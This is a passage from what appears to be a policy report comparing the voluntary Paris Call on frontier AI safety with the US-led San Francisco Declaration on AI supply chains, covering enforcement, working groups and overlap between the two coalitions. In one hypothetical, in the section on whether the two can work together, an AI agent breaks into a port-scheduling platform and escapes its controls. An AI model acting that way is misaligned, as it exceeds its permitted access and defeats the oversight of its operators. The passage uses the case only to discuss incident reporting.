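The best argument for a voluntary text is that it can settle formats and working relationships before there is a law. The European standard for AI security began as a voluntary British code. If Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI start to report their test results in one format, a parliament could later make that format compulsory without having to invent it. Officials would also know whom to call at each company.

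This argument is convincing for the format, the repository and the classification of incidents, because everyone benefits from doing these the same way. It is weaker for outside testing and shutdowns, which can delay a company's product while competitors that did not sign, such as Google, carry on. A company about to release a model has an incentive to decide that an outside test is not "appropriate".

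CeSIA's preferred remedy, enforcement of existing EU law, is also compatible with the Paris Call. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes the European Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documentation, have models evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. On 9 July CeSIA, six other European organisations and several well-known researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, urged the Commission to apply the law. Bengio's organisation LawZero signed the Paris Call four months later, so he evidently sees no contradiction between asking for enforcement and supporting a voluntary text. Within the EU, much depends on whether the Commission uses the powers it already has.

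### What the San Francisco Declaration protects

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and other things AI depends on. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK signed the group's first declaration, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to the South Korean broadcaster KBS. The same six countries signed the San Francisco Declaration together with the United States, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but no company did. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full text.

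The signatories agree on what they want to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They qualify if theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
- **Critical infrastructure** covers ports, transport, communications, logistics and energy networks, as well as the digital platforms that coordinate them.

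The declaration does not mention frontier models or how to test them. A frontier model's weights would probably count as sensitive technology, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its filters. The signatories use the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration has preferred since September. They explain in a footnote that for some of them it means artificial intelligence.

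They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on policies that encourage innovation; the adoption of AI in key sectors; supply-chain cooperation; "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains; and the security and resilience of AI. The last is closest to the cases in this report's earlier sections, since it could help port operators obtain restricted models or set common rules for guarding weights. But the department's announcement does not specify the group's remit, members or start date.

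Allies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June get little reassurance. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the United States does not promise access to any model or advance warning of further restrictions. This offers allies less than the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 delegates had discussed in Evian. The signatories also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" by diversifying their suppliers. They were probably thinking of Chinese minerals, but a British minister could use the same argument for relying less on American AI.

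The declaration contains no penalties, but the signatories stress cooperation in enforcing their existing rules, some of which carry penalties. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from using data centres in third countries to access advanced American AI chips, according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). Although the signatories did not name China, a spokeswoman for its foreign ministry responded the next day that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" on AI.

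### Two coalitions

No government known for certain to have signed the Paris Call also signed the San Francisco Declaration, but if the Dutch list is right, Japan and the UK signed both. Jacob Helberg, the US official who convened the San Francisco signing, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It is unclear whether they did, so the overlap may have grown.

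| | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Six certain, possibly nine | Ten, including the United States |
| Purpose | Make frontier models safer to develop and use | Protect AI supply chains and infrastructure from hostile actors |
| Role of companies | Nine or ten signed and accepted tasks | None signed or accepted tasks |
| Enforcement | None of its own; the EU's AI Act and some national laws impose related duties | None of its own; the signatories' export controls and other laws apply |
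| Next steps | A framework, a format and a repository, without dates | Five proposed working groups, without dates |

Some of these countries had acted together two months earlier. In September the leaders of Australia, Canada, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission warned in a joint statement that efforts to contain AI's risks were not keeping pace with its development. They insisted that AI remain under human control, according to the Australian Computer Society. Their statement seems to be the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris signatories cite as groundwork.

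In November Canada, Finland and Norway signed the Paris Call, while Australia and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The two groups do not necessarily disagree, because a country can want both human control over AI and a secure supply of chips. Australia's prime minister, for instance, also called for a pact between the United States and China modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. But countries that share a concern about control now have two separate work programmes to staff.

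### Can the two work together?

A government can sign both declarations without contradicting itself, because they mostly cover different subjects. They overlap when an AI incident affects infrastructure. Suppose an OpenAI agent broke into a platform that schedules ships in Rotterdam and Singapore. As a signatory of the Paris Call, OpenAI should promptly share what happened with governments and other developers. Singapore and the United States, as signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, would want to keep the platform's weaknesses from hostile actors.

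OpenAI could satisfy both by giving the technical details privately to the two affected governments and telling other developers only how the agent had escaped its controls. But if the two coalitions classified incidents differently, OpenAI might have to file two reports, and one coalition might publish something that the other considered secret. Test results could cause the same dispute, because the Paris signatories want to publish "non-sensitive" findings and the San Francisco signatories want to protect sensitive "knowledge", but neither group has said what counts as sensitive.

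The International Network would be a sensible body to write a single format for test results and incident categories that both coalitions could use. Six of its ten members, including the United States, signed in San Francisco, and at least two, Canada and France, signed in Paris. The United States might accept this arrangement because American methods already shape much of the Network's guidance.

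For now, two sets of expectations are more likely than one shared set. The San Francisco signatories do not refer to the Paris Call, and no official has the job of reconciling the two documents. Some governments also want to remain free to choose their own approach. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

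American companies are in the most awkward position because Anthropic and OpenAI have promised in Paris to support independent evaluation, but their own government has not. If the White House again asked them to keep a new model from foreign testers, they would probably comply, as Anthropic seems to have done in September.

Britain has taken up part of the work. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He has asked UK AISI to develop new international standards with industry and to offer its expertise to other countries. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has welcomed the plan, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The G20 includes the United States and China as well as members of both coalitions, so Burnham can reach governments that did not sign in Paris. But the G20 works by consensus,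 and either the United States or China could block an agreement, so UK AISI and the companies may finish a draft standard well before the G20 reaches one.
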